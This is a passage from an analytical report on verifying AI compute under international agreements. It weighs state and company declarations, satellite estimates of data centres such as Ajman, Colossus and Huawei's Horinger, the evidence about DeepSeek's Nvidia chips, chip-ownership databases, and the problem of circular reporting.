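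## Declarations and company disclosures

A primary disclosure is a statement by a state or company about its own compute. How much a verification body should believe it depends on what the speaker would gain or lose by lying and how likely anyone is to find out.

### What a lie would cost

| Disclosure | Who relies on it | What a lie can cost once someone discovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty declaration | Other states | A formal finding of violation, sanctions, the end of the agreement |
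| Securities filing | Investors | Fines, shareholder lawsuits, sometimes prison |
| Permit application | Local authorities | Fines, a refused permit, an order to remove equipment |
| Technical paper | Other researchers | Reputation |
| Press release | Customers, journalists, politicians | Usually very little |

A state or company has an incentive to lie when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. A false treaty declaration carries the heaviest penalty, but a state that wants a secret AI programme may value it highly and think discovery unlikely. A company has less to gain from lying to investors about its chips, so its securities filings deserve more trust. However, these filings mostly report money, and a filing can give the cost of new servers without stating where the servers are or which chips they contain. False claims in a technical paper carry almost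 no legal risk, but the paper may contain enough detail for specialists to test them.

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it, because few people make such a statement unless it is true. Suppose an agreement caps each company at 10,000 H100e (the figures are invented). Companies above the cap admit it 20% of the time, perhaps because they expect inspectors to find out. Companies below the cap wrongly report that they are above it 1% of the time, through bad bookkeeping. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that a company is above the cap from a base rate of 2% to 29%. A denial is much weaker evidence, because companies above the cap make one 80% of the time and companies below it 99% of the time. It lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.6%.

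AI companies currently gain from looking large, because size attracts customers and investors, but under a compute cap they would gain from looking small. If an agreement set each party's future limit as a share of its first declaration, parties would want to overstate that declaration and understate every later one. A company's record of honest or inflated announcements before an agreement is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its declarations afterwards.

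### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official statements about two data centres with satellite and aerial images. For the 100-megawatt site that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, the study compares the company's announcements with eight satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. For Colossus, which the American company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, it identifies equipment in aerial and satellite images and compares this equipment with permits and statements from the local utility.

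On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman. An image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study notes, but if it meant the frame, the announcement was about four months early.

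Khazna had also promised in October 2024 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Builders don't like to announce delays, and the images fit the later date much better. The company therefore gave an unflattering date that was apparently right in the same month that it made a flattering statement that was apparently false.

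At xAI's Memphis site, the official record understated the number of gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 on the site by April 2025. An estimate of the site's generating capacity based on the permit that spring would have missed 20 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The authorities approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

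The utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was more useful. It had published the planned capacity of one large substation, 150 megawatts. A later image shows a second substation of about the same size, which suggests a similar capacity, and this matches the utility's announcement that it would supply another 150 megawatts. The utility knew the figure because it was selling the power. A verification body could ask a data centre's suppliers for their figures too, although a state-owned utility might coordinate its answer with the government.

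Two sites can't show how often companies misstate things, especially since a researcher picked them because good images were available. But each error fits its audience. Khazna's announcement was for people it wanted to impress and overstated how much had been built, while xAI's permit was for a regulator and covered less equipment than the site had. Under a cap on compute, a verification body should expect errors more like xAI's in Memphis.

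### Correct and complete

The locations of Ajman and Colossus were widely known, but a declaration can be accurate about every site it lists and still leave one out. Nuclear inspectors therefore ask separately whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The IAEA (2013) stated that its standard agreements give it the right and the obligation to verify both correctness and completeness.

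Inspectors can check whether the entries in a declaration are correct, but they can't tell from the declaration alone whether it is complete. If a state declares 40,000 chips at six sites, inspectors can visit those sites, count the chips and check serial numbers, but they will learn almost nothing about a seventh site. A state that was hiding one competently would declare the other six accurately, because an error there would attract attention. To judge completeness, the verification body needs evidence from other sources, such as sales records, electricity data, satellite images and tips.

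In the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and the IAEA responded with a multi-year effort to become better at finding undeclared activities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record and found that the older system, built around declared facilities, had repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case the programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The strongest version of the system, which gives inspectors wider access, has no known major failures, though the record would not include a facility that nobody has found.

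Completeness remains much harder to establish. In 2024, 137 states had both a standard agreement and the additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. The IAEA therefore could not vouch for completeness in nearly half of the states that had given it the most access, though it was not accusing them of hiding anything.

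Some governments have disputed that the IAEA may look for undeclared material under the standard agreements. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* responds by explaining the legal basis for doing so. An AI agreement should state explicitly that the verification body may check whether declarations are complete. Otherwise, a party could argue that inspectors may visit only the sites it declared.

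### North Korea's 1992 declaration

Inspectors can't confirm from a declaration that it is complete, but they can sometimes use its contents to show that it isn't. North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), North Korea reported separating about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. It said staff had done this in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

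Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled the purified metal. The wipes allowed them to work out when the plutonium had been purified. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. The amount of americium-241 is about 5% of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year, 10% after two years and 16% after three. The samples indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

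The laboratories also compared the mixture of plutonium isotopes in the product with that in the traces left in the waste. If both had come from the same fuel, the proportions should have matched, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). He argued that there should be waste somewhere that matched the declared plutonium, and plutonium that matched the declared waste. The mixture also indicated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or been used more intensively, than North Korea had declared.

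North Korea attributed the mismatch to waste from a 1975 experiment that had mixed with newer waste, and argued that the inspectors had misjudged how unevenly a reactor uses its fuel. Albright reported that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea also provided few operating records to support its account.

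The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. The extra material would be a few tens of grams at most if it came from an older research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the small reactor at Yongbyon. Albright estimated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. This estimate rested partly on intelligence, and he warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating.

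The inconsistencies gave inspectors a reason to ask for access elsewhere. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from member states showed two apparent waste sites near the plant. Workers had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a two-storey building with its lower floor hidden behind banked-up soil. Two officials had visited this building in September 1992, before they saw the pictures, and found what looked like an ordinary one-storey building with some military equipment inside. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site, saying that both were military.

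On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had refused access and information, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, which is a weaker claim than finding that some had. Nearly a decade later the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on the next crisis.

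The inspectors could catch the contradiction because North Korea had declared so much detail. If it had reported only 100 grams of plutonium, without the year, the fuel or the number of campaigns, they would have had much less to check against the samples. An AI agreement should therefore require states to declare more than the number of chips. Purchase dates, serial numbers, repair records and electricity use all depend on one another, so it is hard to falsify one without making it inconsistent with the rest. Suppose a state declares 10,000 H100s at a site and, separately, an average power draw of 40 megawatts. With servers and cooling, those chips need roughly 14 megawatts. The verification body could then ask what uses the other 26, which could be going to older computers, a factory next door or undeclared chips.

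Most such discrepancies will be innocent. Blix told the Security Council that errors in nuclear declarations were common and that inspectors normally cleared them up. North Korea's errors stood out because months of discussion didn't resolve them and because the country closed off the places that might have explained them. A body verifying AI compute should expect many errors in the first year, and should pay most attention to those that a party could easily resolve but doesn't. A consistent declaration is only weak evidence of a complete one, because a careful state is likely to give a secret site its own power, staff and suppliers so that nothing in the declaration conflicts with it.

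### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

No treaty has required a company to declare its AI chips. The long dispute over the Chinese developer DeepSeek is about American export controls, but it shows what disclosures and accusations about chips look like.

DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek certainly knew how many chips it used, but the statement also served its interests, because a small number made its engineers look efficient and naming the H800 made its purchases look legal.

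Some evidence supports DeepSeek's account. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis Will DePue published in November 2026, estimates from V3's size and the amount of training data that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. This mostly tests whether DeepSeek's account is consistent, since outsiders know the amount of data only from DeepSeek. Nvidia's own records provide more independent support, because Nvidia was in a position to know and the records embarrassed it. They describe joint work to adapt DeepSeek's R1 model to the H800, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made them public in a letter criticising Nvidia. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later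 used by China's military*, reported the same letter, so the two articles don't confirm each other.

Outside estimates were much larger. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The House committee repeated this figure in a report that year and credited SemiAnalysis, so the report does not add a second estimate. SemiAnalysis has industry contacts but no right to inspect anything, and publishing striking numbers that nobody else has helps it win customers. The committee, which wanted tighter export controls, stressed that the chips were restricted at the time of its report, but many of them had been legal to sell to China when Nvidia made them.

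The count of 60,000 chips also overstates the computing power. Measured by peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an A100 is worth about a third of an H100 and an H20 about 15%, so the total is about 28,000 H100e. The H20s make up half of the chips but only about a sixth of the computing power.

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips in one training run. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company could use 60,000 in total, including those for experiments, other models and serving customers. Both numbers could be right, although people often treat them as conflicting. A company can also train on chips it doesn't own, by renting them or borrowing from an affiliate. DeepSeek's founder also founded High-Flyer, an investment firm that built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, and a declaration covering only DeepSeek's property could omit that cluster and still be accurate. An agreement would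 have to require separate figures for chips owned, chips rented and chips used in each large run.

### The restricted chips

A more serious allegation followed in December 2025, when The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was working with several thousand Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to the summary in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers installed the chips in data centres in other countries, waited for the server makers to inspect them, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The Information's sources were anonymous, and could have been people inside a smuggling operation or a hostile competitor with only partial, second-hand knowledge.

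Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not seen any substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" or received tips about them, and that the idea seemed "far-fetched". Nvidia spoke only about what it had seen, so its statement falls short of a denial. It also had little reason to look hard, because proof of smuggling would invite stricter controls on its sales. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had found gaps in the company's due diligence, which makes its failure to see evidence even less informative.

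In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Arab News reported that the official would not explain how the government knew. An intelligence service could plausibly find this out, but the administration was defending its export policy, and an anonymous official loses nothing by being wrong. Later reports of another DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia do not corroborate the official's account. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a project that would use Chinese chips and start operating in late 2027 at the earliest.

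DePue's analysis in November provided the first published technical evidence. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of those numbers survive in the finished model, which DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for one that reproduced the traces. The traces in V3 matched Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and H800, while those in the two V4 models, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell.

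With that many combinations, luck alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation, but the strongest evidence for the six Chinese models that Unemployment Labs linked to Blackwell ran from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also agreed with the developer in all 24 cases where the developer had disclosed its hardware. If the method were wrong more than about 12% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. The 24 cases also suggest that developers who disclose their hardware usually tell the truth about it, though those with something to hide may not disclose it.

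DePue used to work for OpenAI, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek. DePue's motives matter less than those of the official or The Information's sources, because other researchers can download the same models and repeat the search.

The analysis shows which type of chip DeepSeek used to start the V4 models, and the company very likely trained them on the same type. For V4-Pro, the larger of the two, DePue estimates 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000, which is compatible with the "several thousand" of December 2025. The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it can't settle whether DeepSeek trained V3 only on chips that were legal to buy.

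It is also unclear where the Blackwells are and how DeepSeek got to use them. They may have been smuggled. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) described another possible route, in which Chinese companies bought them through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad, which was still legal when DeepSeek released V4. V4-Pro's traces count slightly against smuggling because they match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in very large racks. The people who described the smuggling said that smugglers preferred smaller eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reported that in July 2026 the US Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

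As of early December 2026, the evidence establishes that DeepSeek used Hopper chips for V3 and at least started V4 on Blackwells. The figure of 2,048 chips for V3 is credible but comes only from DeepSeek. No published evidence establishes where the Blackwells are, how DeepSeek obtained them, or that anyone broke American law. DeepSeek's total holdings are just as uncertain. The estimate of 60,000 chips is almost two years old and includes no Blackwells.

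## Databases of chips and data centres

Research on a whole country's chips usually starts with a database, whose entries can be estimates even though they look like plain facts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the non-profit research institute's list of AI data centres, puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e. To reach this figure, the researchers counted cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time.

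A database entry is a judgment based on other sources, which may differ widely in quality. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which parts are observations and which are assumptions. If the publisher shows how it reached the number, a verification body can grade each step and replace any it distrusts. Without those steps, the body can judge the entry only by how reliable it considers the publisher.

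### Accuracy, coverage and the pattern of the gaps

Like a declaration, a database can be accurate about everything it lists and still leave a lot out. Its coverage is the share of existing sites or chips that it includes. It also matters whether the gaps are random.

A database's accuracy and coverage alone don't determine how likely it is to include a secret data centre. Suppose a list includes 50 of a country's 100 data centres and is right about all of them. A secret data centre would have an even chance of being on the list if the compilers chose the 50 at random, but almost no chance if they took them from press releases.

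### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of candidate data centres from company announcements, news stories, social media, other databases and their own earlier work, then look for the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

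From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Few other buildings have all of these. Permits add details that images can't show. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the capacity of each, the owner and the planned buildings. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install too little backup to cover their peak. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put permits online.

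The most common way to estimate a site's power is from its cooling. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much they can use. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. The estimate then takes two steps:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

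number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The researchers sometimes know which chips a site uses, but more often they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

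The first step worked best for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates will be less accurate than this. Epoch AI states that the real cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. The model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but this range overstates its accuracy because the researchers tuned it partly on the same figures. Epoch AI more cautiously puts four out of five estimates of IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For sites listed at 100 megawatts, this means that four out of five would actually have between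 71 and 140 megawatts.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can distort an estimate more than the model's ordinary error does. The researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they knew was unrealistic for a building of that size. A more plausible wrong estimate might have stayed in the database. The model doesn't apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside. Other designs may cause similar problems. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts whose cooling design has no central chillers.

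Epoch AI compares several estimates where it can. For the Stargate data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Most other entries will have less support, because few sites have attracted as much attention.

Epoch AI's database included about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it included 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI added a great deal of the missing compute by searching harder, which suggests that much of what was missing in 2025 had never been secret.

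Most of the sites Epoch AI lists are in the United States, where permit documents are easiest to get. Its researchers mostly add the largest sites first, although they accept smaller ones abroad, and they leave out most sites that opened before 2024. They warn that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 100 megawatts is enough for about 70,000 H100s. A site small enough to be missing from the database could therefore hold thousands of times the 16 H100e at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

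### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's other dataset starts from sales instead of buildings. The researchers estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news stories, and then divide the total among owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, give these totals from it:

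| Owner | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All | 20.2 million | 100% |

The figures are labelled as chips, but they are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world total, and the Chinese share at just over 5%. Both fit a total of about 20 million H100e. The unit matters to anyone looking for physical chips, because the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner could be 4.5 million H100s or 1.8 million of the newer B200s.

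Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 15.7 million chips as traced to an owner, which makes the work sound more thorough than it was. The researchers divided up estimated sales and did not follow the chips from the factory. They lacked the information to assign the 4.5 million to a particular company.

Most of those chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies as the most important group, followed by government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, had 850 megawatts of active data centres. If these contained only H100s, CoreWeave alone would have about 600,000 H100e, or nearly a fifth of the "other" row. The Chinese row contains mainly Huawei's own chips and those that Nvidia and AMD sold to Chinese companies through official channels. Smuggled chips are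 in a separate estimate that users have to switch on.

An untraced chip is therefore not necessarily hidden, and its owner may be ready to declare it once an agreement requires it. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. The dataset lists Google as the owner of 5 million H100e, but doesn't show where they are or who uses them. When a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer, the dataset assigns them to the cloud company. A party could build a secret site using only chips from the first row of the table.

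In October 2026 Epoch AI added a third dataset, described in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that uses customs and production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. It should help locate chips, though smugglers have a strong incentive to keep their shipments out of customs records or describe them as something else.

A verification body could look for hidden chips by subtracting the chips at a company's known sites from the chips it owns, but some of the remainder may be chips that are not yet installed. The reference scenario in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* has a three-month delay between sale and operation, which leaves about 16 million H100e running out of 20 million sold. The difference of about 4 million H100e is nearly as large as the whole untraced remainder.

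For some owners, subtracting the chips in known data centres from the chips owned can't reveal chips at unknown sites. Epoch AI estimated how many chips xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so chips at an unknown xAI site would be missing from both figures. Amazon's figure partly has the same problem. Epoch AI avoids this circularity by using only the independent parts of the ownership data to infer what a site contains, and anyone who combines the datasets has to do the same.

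### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used both methods to assess a Chinese site from outside. They bought high-resolution satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. They concluded that the zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and excluded it from their estimate. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling.

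| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find buildings suited to AI | 4 buildings | Satellite images |
| Estimate the IT power they could support | 286 MW | Cooling model |
| Allow for empty racks | About 76% occupied | Reported rate for the surrounding development area |
| Count only buildings in operation | 3 buildings, 170 MW | Vapour, moving fans, parked cars, a public notice |
| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier |
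| Convert to H100e | 81,000 | Huawei's figures for chip performance |

Images gave two signs that buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning. Epoch AI dated the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August 2026 for the third. The fourth was complete but had shown no sign of operating, and Epoch AI expected it to start in December.

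The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100e (an invented figure), the estimate couldn't show whether Huawei was complying, because the limit falls inside that interval. The estimate is still precise enough to distinguish Horinger from the largest American sites. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site discussed earlier.

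A verification body should worry most about the assumed type of chip. Huawei's chips use far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing power. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene at 824 megawatts and about 1 million H100e. At that ratio, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 210,000 H100e, well above the top of the published range. Nothing suggests that Huawei has filled the halls with Nvidia chips, and it has an obvious reason to use its own. But a party that did put undeclared foreign chips in a known building could make an estimate of this kind too low by more than half without changing how the cooling towers look.

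Cottier and Bye checked their answer against Huawei's total sales. They estimated that Horinger had used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. This check would catch a figure that was far too high, but it is weak against moderate errors because a site with half or twice as many chips would also have passed.

Horinger also wasn't hidden. The land clearing followed an official ceremony, Huawei's documents described the servers, and a local government announced that one building had passed a completion step. The study is therefore evidence of how well outsiders can measure a large Chinese site they already know about, but not of how likely they would be to find an unannounced one.

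### Commercial lists and an older count

Other organisations have counted far more Chinese data centres than Epoch AI, mostly because they count different things. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 AI data centres. Strider is a company that sells intelligence, and SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a non-profit that works to strengthen America's position in AI. Their list includes only sites that belonged to a Chinese organisation, were publicly announced before March 2025, and appeared in Chinese sources as an "intelligence computing center" or a supercomputing centre used for AI. Of the 207 sites, 106 were operating and the rest had only been announced. Two of the sites were outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

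Their headline figure is more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), compared with an official Chinese target of 105 for AI in 2025. It covers the 184 sites for which they found a capacity, including some that have been announced but are not yet working. 750 exaflops is about 380,000 H100e if the sources meant 8-bit operations, and twice that if they meant 16-bit operations.

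Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, introduced SemiAnalysis's much broader paid database, which covers over 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. It includes data centres of all kinds, and the firm plans to add AI capacity later. They write that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to stress the flaws in other estimates, but definitions alone can produce large differences. Its own total would have been about 74 gigawatts if it had included projects with a planned date and projects that companies have only announced.

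Buyers of the SemiAnalysis database can see who rents each building and when capacity will arrive, but outsiders can't check how the firm knows this. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the firm sells its worldwide model instead of publishing it. The Federation also points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but explains little about how to read the images. Another researcher could repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic but might identify the cooling units in the images differently.

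The two publishers don't always agree, even about famous American sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* found that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. They may have been ranking slightly different things, but a reader without access to the paid model can't easily check.

The sellers' interests differ. Strider and SCSP call for a national American response to China's building programme, and a large total helps that case. SemiAnalysis's customers use its data to make investment decisions, so it has good reason to get commercial sites right. It has much less reason to look for a secret government data centre, which might have no landlord, tenant or shares to trade.

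Koopmanschap and Barten report that Pilz and Heim (2023), writing before the AI building boom, estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide (with 70% confidence) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Pilz and Heim thought the first figure was probably too low because many Chinese and company-owned facilities were missing. These estimates are out of date and cover data centres of all kinds, but they show why a small undeclared site would be hard to single out, since even in 2023 it could have been any of thousands of similar buildings.

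### What it means when a site is not on the list

If inspectors find a large AI data centre that isn't in Epoch AI's database, its absence is weak evidence that the site is hidden, because the database is missing about 54% of all AI compute. If it is missing the same share of ordinary sites and every hidden site, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.54, or about 1.9, which raises a base rate of 2% to less than 4%. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for coverage, the result would be about 3% or 9%. The ratio would be closer to 1 for a small site, or for one in a country that the database covers poorly.

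These databases are also weak evidence that a state has no secret sites. A state might argue that Epoch AI's researchers have searched its territory and listed only sites that it declared. If the 46% coverage were the chance of finding a secret site, this result would cut the probability that one exists from 2% to about 1%. But the researchers start mainly from announcements, news and permits, and a state hiding a site would try to avoid all of these. If the real chance of listing such a site were 5% (an invented figure), the probability would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. Strider and SCSP's list is even weaker evidence, because a site that nobody had announced couldn't meet their criteria.

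Coverage could also get worse under an agreement, because companies would have less reason to publicise their data centres if every chip counted against a limit.

An entry in a database that is missing from a declaration is much more useful. The body would have a location, dated images and the researchers' reasons for thinking the building contains AI chips, and could ask the party to explain the omission. It would first have to check that both lists group buildings into sites the same way. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, so two entries in a declaration may correspond to one entry in the database.

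## Press reports, tips and the problem of repeated sources

Databases, company statements and government letters about AI chips often repeat something that a newspaper printed first. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when readers mistake such repetitions for separate confirmations. A verification body that counts each repetition as new evidence can become almost certain of a claim that only one person made.

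### What independence means

Two sources are independent if their errors have no common cause. In terms of probability, reports A and B are independent with regard to a claim if

P(A and B | claim true) = P(A | claim true) × P(B | claim true)

and the same equation holds when the claim is false. The vertical bar means "given that". Independent reports still tend to agree, because both respond to the same facts. But for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, the first report would be no help in predicting the second.

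For any two reports, independent or not,

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given that A already exists

The earlier tip has a ratio of 5 because it reaches the body in 50% of cases where a state hides a data centre and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. A second, independent tip of the same quality raises the combined ratio to 25. A copy of the first tip appears whenever the first tip does, whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the total stays at 5 however many copies arrive.

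Many cases fall in between. Suppose two journalists who spoke to the same official report the same hidden data centre. The second journalist may have relied entirely on the official or may have found the story separately. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of complete reliance, assuming a base rate of 2%.

| Chance that the second report depends entirely on the same official | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden data centre |
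|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 34% |
| 10% | 14.5 | 23% |
| 50% | 6.8 | 12% |
| 100% | 5 | 9% |

Even a 10% chance that the second report copied the first removes much of the second report's value as evidence. Two journalists would rarely make the same mistake independently, so when the claim is false, copying accounts for about half of the cases in which the second report agrees with the first.

A repeated story adds some evidence if the second newspaper tries to check it first. If editors repeat 90% of the true stories they check and 60% of the false ones, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, much less than 5.

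Sources can also be independent on one claim and dependent on another. Two reporters may count a company's chip imports from different records but rely on the same official for the claim that the chips were smuggled. Shared data can make sources dependent too. Two analysts who buy the same customs data will make the same mistake if a clerk entered a shipment twice.

### Curveball

In the best-documented failure of this kind, American intelligence agencies relied on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. From early 2000 he claimed that Iraq had mobile units for producing biological weapons. A presidential commission later investigated how his story became central to the American case about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

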